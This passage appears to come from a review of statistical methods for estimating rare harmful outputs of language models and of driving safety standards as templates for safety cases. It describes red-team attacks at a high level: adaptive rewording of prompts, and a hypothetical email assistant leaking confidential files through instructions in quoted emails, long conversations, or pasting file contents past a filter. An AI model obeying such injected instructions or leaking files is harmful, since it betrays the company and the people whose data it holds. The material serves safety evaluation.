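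Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a very similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in 8 million to 28%.

Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, which resembles splitting and needs no separate proposal model. Suppose the target has started 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. Partway through, its internal activations suggest that 95 are harmless and five may become toxic. The program continues 50 replies from each group, copying some and dropping others. The harmless group keeps its total weight of 0.95 and the worrying group keeps 0.05, so each worrying reply now has a weight of 0.001. If four of them end up toxic and none of the others do, the estimated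 probability of a toxic reply is 0.004.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average, regardless of how the program groups the replies. A single run can still be badly wrong. If the groups don't predict which replies will become toxic, most runs may return zero and a few may give an estimate that is far too high. Testers can reuse the same replies if they change the definition of a failure, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may miss the new failures.

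Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a third approach. They estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story off and let the model write a new ending, keeping versions with unusual readability scores more often. They collect samples using different strengths of this preference, then combine them, correct for the preference and calculate error margins. They present the method as a starting point for work on larger models and safety failures.

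A developer could apply methods like these to a random sample of real conversations, estimate r(x) for each, and average the results. This would reveal the first chatbot's failures without sampling a million replies. The second chatbot would probably still look safe, because a moderate sample would be unlikely to include the prompt that makes it fail.

### Rare prompts

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the opposite case, where the prompts vary and the model always picks its most likely next token. They estimate how often a random prompt makes a small model choose a particular token, when that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They could check their estimates because earlier researchers had run the same models on about 4 billion random prompts.

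Importance sampling over prompts often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no prompt that produced them. Another existing method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to the activations, gave less biased but more scattered estimates.

Which method is best depends on the relative cost of overestimates and underestimates. Parulekar and Liu therefore score estimates with an adjustable proper scoring rule, under which an estimator gets the best expected score by giving its honest best estimate. If m is the estimate divided by the true probability, one version of the penalty is

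ln m + 1/m − 1

A correct estimate has a penalty of zero, one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite penalty under the formula above, so Parulekar and Liu add a small correction that keeps the penalty large but finite. The recombination method did best with this version of the penalty because it rarely underestimated. With a version that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, the splitting method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could do serious harm has good reason to penalise underestimates more.

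### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures on prompts they haven't tested. They call r(x), the probability that prompt x produces a failure, the prompt's elicitation probability, and look at how its highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. A sample of 1,000 prompts may contain none that reliably causes a failure, but its few highest values can be used to estimate how quickly the maximum rises as more prompts are added.

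Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−9, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, and the method assumes it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The method therefore predicts about 10^−4 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10^−2.7, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, gives conditions under which the trend should hold.

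The tests used several Claude models and machine-written requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, that figure was 72% and the average miss was about 50-fold, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data.

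Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other harmful replies. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many replies and checked them for a relevant keyword. Those forecasts were off by only about 1.5-fold on average. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test sample, so the method's accuracy for billions of prompts is unknown.

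The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to allocate its compute. In choices between many prompts from a model that needs less compute and fewer prompts from a better model, using the forecasts identified the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The forecasts were correct 79% of the time when the difference was large.

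### When attackers change the distribution

These methods make different assumptions about the prompts a model will receive.

| Method | Estimate | Assumption about prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Chance of a harmful reply to one prompt | None, but the estimate applies only to that prompt |
| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Chance of a rare reply to one prompt | None, but the estimate applies only to that prompt |
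| Splitting over activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Chance that a random prompt produces a given token | The tester has specified the right distribution of prompts |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Worst cases among many new prompts | Test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution |

Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the worst cases among new prompts, which requires the same assumption as Jones and colleagues' extrapolation. The assumption held automatically in Angell and colleagues' experiment because they randomly split one collection of reworded requests into test and deployment sets.

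An attacker who learns from each attempt breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, the worst of 100,000 prompts had a 0.2% chance of causing a failure, so a forecast that counts each prompt once adds only 0.2% to the total for it. An attacker who notices that this prompt is promising can send it a thousand times, which gives an 86% chance of at least one failure. The attacker can also reword it, and the xenophobia example shows how much a few different words can matter. An entirely new kind of attack may not resemble anything in the test sample, in which case the trend among the old prompts gives no basis for a forecast.

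Jones and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who don't adapt. They suggest that developers keep measuring after release, tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic and updating the forecast as those probabilities rise. This would catch gradual changes, but an attacker who develops a prompt on a copy of the model or a similar one might cause a failure with the first message the developer sees.

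## What driving safety standards accept as evidence from search

Whether or not a search finds failures, someone has to decide if the system is safe enough to release. Car makers support that decision with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and published standards guide how they build it. Two are especially relevant to perception. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, and UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision.

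### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a clear road that the car handles well | Area 2: fog that made the car brake for nothing in tests |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested junction that the car would handle well | Area 3: an untested mix of fog and low sun in which the car would miss a pedestrian |

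*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the aim as making hazardous behaviour less likely in both known and unknown scenarios. A search helps by finding unknown hazardous scenarios. If it finds the mix of fog and low sun, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. Engineers can then change the car, and if the new version handles it safely, the scenario moves to area 1.

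*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through the standard clause by clause. In clause 7, developers look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. Clause 8 covers changes to the system, and clause 10 covers tests of known hazardous scenarios. A search can contribute directly to all three. Clause 11 is harder because developers must show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and finding some of these scenarios doesn't show how many remain.

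These clauses recommend a broad range of methods. Putze and colleagues report that clause 7 relies on expert knowledge, which developers may supplement with inductive, deductive or exploratory methods. For clause 11, Betschinske and colleagues mention exploring real-world scenarios and long-term fleet tests. The standard's introduction also lists simulation and the injection of potential triggering conditions (ISO, 2022). A search program could carry out several of these methods, although none of the descriptions mentions optimisation. A related standard, ISO 34502, comes closer to describing search. It includes an annex on constrained random testing as a way to identify unknown critical scenarios, but the annex is guidance, not a requirement (ISO, 2022).

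### From an acceptable risk to a test distance

Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk a system poses to society. A search finds scenarios where the microscopic risk is high. The decision to release a car also depends on its residual risk, the macroscopic risk that remains after all safety measures.

To judge residual risk, developers need an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is reasonable, and a validation target, which is a test result that would show the car meets the criterion. An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example for automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, so the annex requires such braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.

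Suppose human drivers have one rear-end collision per 2 million kilometres. If unintended braking follows a Poisson distribution, the distance the car must drive without any is

distance = −ln(α) / accepted rate

where α is the chance of passing a car that is too dangerous. With α at 5%, this gives 6 million kilometres, by the same calculation as the 3/n bound. If the car brakes for no reason once during the test, it fails. Engineers can't simply extend the drive until the average looks good enough, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad car. If they modify the car, they have to start again from zero.

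The required test distance falls if the calculation accounts for most unintended braking being harmless. If another car is following closely in 10% of cases, and its driver fails to stop in half of those, only one unintended braking in twenty causes a collision. The acceptable rate is then one unintended braking per 100,000 kilometres, which reduces the test to 300,000 kilometres.

The test route must also resemble normal driving. *A system safety assurance framework* points out that even 11 billion miles on a clear, straight road in sunshine may not show that a car is safe in changing traffic and weather.

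### Thin on numbers

Putze and colleagues argue that ISO 21448 gives developers too little help with such calculations. Its binding requirements appear only in short, abstract statements of objectives, and developers may evaluate every risk qualitatively. When they first evaluate a hazard, they rate severity and controllability only as zero or not zero and don't consider exposure. Yet the standard promotes numerical acceptance criteria, which developers can't check with qualitative evaluations alone. This matters because German rules treat compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

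They also find mistakes in the annex's method for shortening the test. The method covers one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same injury and their probabilities add up. It also takes the share of harmful cases from field data, as though that share were the same for every car. A car that mostly uses motorways will meet different traffic from one that rarely does, so its developer has to measure the share again or justify reusing the old one.

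Betschinske and colleagues compare ten ways of reducing the amount of road testing. One estimates how often a rare failure happens by measuring a more common event that precedes it and how often that event leads to the failure. For example, an emergency brake activates needlessly only after the software has wrongly predicted a collision. If these false predictions are much more common than false braking, engineers can measure their rate with less driving. They can then estimate separately how often a false prediction leads to braking, perhaps from recordings made with older cars, and multiply the two figures. If each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the product has at most a 5% chance of being too low. But the older recordings must produce the same kinds of false prediction as the new car, and nobody has yet established how to prove that.

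None of the ten methods fully replaces road tests. Choosing routes that produce many relevant events, the method closest to a search, received the worst rating for both validity and readiness for use. The researchers stress that the ratings are their own judgement, but the low mark for validity makes sense because the failure rate on difficult routes differs from the rate in ordinary driving.

Simulation could further reduce real driving if engineers knew how to combine it with other tests. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* examined a draft of ISO 21448 and found no details on how to combine simulation with track tests and real driving. A newer standard, ISO 34505, covers choosing test cases. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) dates the standard to June 2025 and lists a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity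 among the criteria in its scope. A search that records a scenario's frequency along with the failure would be more useful to engineers than one that reports only the failure.

### UL 4600 and the structure of an argument

UL 4600 starts from the safety case. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explained the first edition to mine-safety specialists with three questions: what "safe" means (the claim), why the developer thinks the system is safe (the argument), and where the data are (the evidence). A list of failed attacks is evidence, but it becomes part of a safety case only when someone states which claim it supports and why.

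The third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers the whole life of a vehicle and anything its safety depends on, including infrastructure and support services. It includes lists of prompts to remind developers of hazards they might overlook. UL calls these lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. UL also calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so working through every prompt doesn't prove that the list of hazards is complete. A search can't prove this either, but it can suggest hazards to add.

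UL's statement of scope includes tools and techniques, but it doesn't mention search or simulation or specify what share of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests must cover. A developer who relies on simulated tests would therefore have to claim separately that the simulator is accurate and support that claim with evidence, such as the paired track runs by Fremont and colleagues.

Fratrik and Nneji say that feedback after release is essential. Developers choose safety performance indicators, which measure whether the vehicle behaves safely and whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. If the case assumes that pedestrians rarely step out from between parked cars, an indicator can count how often they do. When the count is too high, developers have to find out why and correct the vehicle, the safety case or both.

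### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Few companies publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues published one, along with the software and data, for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike those in the training data so that the car doesn't brake for something like a traffic cone.

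The operational design domain is deliberately as simple as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case has 34 parts. The table lists some of its claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What the tests support |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK recognises at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres | 94.4% in images from independent testers | Yes, for the three simulated people in those images |
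| It recognises pedestrians whatever they look like | Separate results for a man, a woman and a child | Only partly |
| It brakes when it is about to hit a pedestrian | It braked in all 25 scenarios, and in 25 more with small random changes | Yes, in these scenarios, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of the first 25 |
| It doesn't brake for other objects | It never braked for a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid | Yes, for plain shapes, but not for animals or real road debris |
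| The test platform represents the one SMIRK will run on | Both are the same simulator | Yes, but it says nothing about a real road |

The second claim shows how an average can hide a weakness. SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The first network alone missed 0.18% but raised too many false alarms. Adding the anomaly detector fixed this but increased the misses to 3.2%, still well within the limit. But by the published counts, about 92% of the additional misses involved the one adult man in the test images, a construction worker. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, and each simulated person appeared in about the same number of images, so SMIRK missed the worker about 8% of the time at that distance. Borg and colleagues checked children separately because that group had the most errors overall, and found that SMIRK met its limits for them. A search rewarded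 for missed pedestrians would probably have found the worker quickly.

The tests required SMIRK only to start braking, so the two collisions did not count against it. In one collision, a pedestrian 20 metres away was running towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit the pedestrian. Whether any brake could have prevented this is a separate question, like the question about pedestrians who walk into a stopped car.

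Borg and colleagues gathered all of this evidence without an optimising search. They divided each parameter, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, into a few ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations. They then chose 25 scenarios that together included every pair of ranges at least once. They consider such systematic coverage a necessary starting point for a safety argument, and search a useful complement that can pinpoint weaknesses and guide changes. Although neither method gives a failure rate, this division is sensible because an assessor can see from a grid what the testers tried, whereas a search concentrates on wherever failures seem likely.

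### An argument for an email assistant

The same structure can work for red-teaming evidence. Suppose the developer of the email assistant has fixed the three weaknesses that let the assistant send confidential files to outsiders. The developer wants to claim that, in ordinary use at one company, the assistant now leaks a file in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations.

| Claim | Red-teaming evidence | Does it support the claim? |
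|---|---|---|
| The original assistant had these three weaknesses | Prompts that caused leaks, confirmed in the outgoing mail | Yes |
| The repairs work | The old prompts and new wordings of them, run many times on the repaired assistant | Yes, against those attacks |
| The repaired assistant withstands a stated amount of effort | A new search that found no leaks | Yes, for that kind of attacker and that budget |
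| It has no other weaknesses | The same search | No |
| It leaks in fewer than one ordinary conversation in 100,000 | The same search | No |

For the third claim, the developer has to describe the search effort precisely. "Red-teamers found no leaks" could describe an afternoon of manual attempts or a million attempts by a trained attacker. An assessor needs to know how many attempts and turns the attacker had, whether it could read the files and revise its messages after a refusal, how many leaks the judge would have missed, and how many planted flaws the search found.

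Supporting the last claim with 95% confidence would take a random sample of about 300,000 ordinary conversations without a leak. If a leak appears after 200,000 and the developer repairs the cause, the count starts again, as it does for the car. The developer can decide beforehand to allow one leak, but then needs about 474,000 conversations.

Search can greatly reduce the testing needed when it identifies a trigger. One of the three weaknesses was that the assistant lost track of the confidentiality rule in long conversations. Suppose the company can infer from its records, with 97.5% confidence, that at most one conversation in 500 is that long. To keep leaks of this kind below one in 100,000 conversations, the developer has to show that fewer than one long conversation in 200 leaks. About 740 randomly chosen long conversations without a leak are enough to show this with 97.5% confidence,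 which gives 95% confidence in the two results together. Betschinske and colleagues describe this method for false braking. The developer needed the search to learn that long conversations were the ones to count, but had to estimate both rates from other data.

The shortcut covers only one cause of leaks, but leaks from the other weaknesses, and from any that nobody has found, count towards the same limit. One of the other weaknesses was obeying instructions in quoted emails. How often that causes a leak depends partly on how many people attack the company, which the company's past records may not predict.

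The developer could also add a filter that blocks confidential attachments to outside addresses. If the assistant tries to send such an attachment in one of every thousand conversations and the filter misses one in a hundred, the leak rate is one in 100,000 conversations, provided the two fail independently. ISO 21448 allows a similar argument for redundant sensors, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that it fails if the parts share a weakness. Red-teaming is well suited to checking for shared weaknesses. If attackers find that the assistant will paste a file's contents into the message, one request gets past both the assistant and the filter, and the developer can no longer multiply the two rates.

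### How official rules treat red-teaming

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Its safety and security chapter lists red-teaming, benchmarks and simulations among the methods of evaluating a model. Estimating the probability and severity of harm and monitoring the model after release are separate steps, so the code doesn't treat a red-team result as a risk estimate. But it lets developers express their risk estimates in qualitative terms, which Putze and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for allowing.

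OpenAI also separates the two, using red-teaming to look for failures too rare to show up in the conversations it replays. Its evidence about those failures is mostly the kind in the first three rows of the email table. An assessor can see which attacks work and how much effort went into others without success, but has no failure rate to compare with an acceptance criterion.

### Standards written for a bounded function

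One objection to using driving standards as a model for language models is that the standards assume a bounded function. ISO 21448 defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality, and its process starts from that specification. The standard covers fully automated cars that can operate anywhere, but driving is still their only function. A general-purpose assistant may write a contract in one conversation and discuss a rash in the next, and no document specifies correct behaviour in both.

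ISO 21448 fits language models less well when users are hostile, because it excludes attacks and therefore many of the failures that red-teamers look for. UL 4600 does cover foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but it leaves the details of information security to other standards.

The objection is strongest against claims about completeness or an overall failure rate. If a safety case for one pedestrian on an empty road requires 34 parts, nobody is likely to write a complete one for everything people do with a chatbot. The objection is much weaker against the claim that a repair stops a known attack, because an assessor can check that without a list of every possible use.

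A company that gives an assistant a single job can also set its own boundary, as Khlaaf recommends. It then needs evidence that the assistant stays within that job. The developer of the underlying model can tell the company which weaknesses red-teamers have found and which attacks the fixes withstand. The company still has to measure the leak rate itself, because the rate depends on the company's own files, tools and staff.
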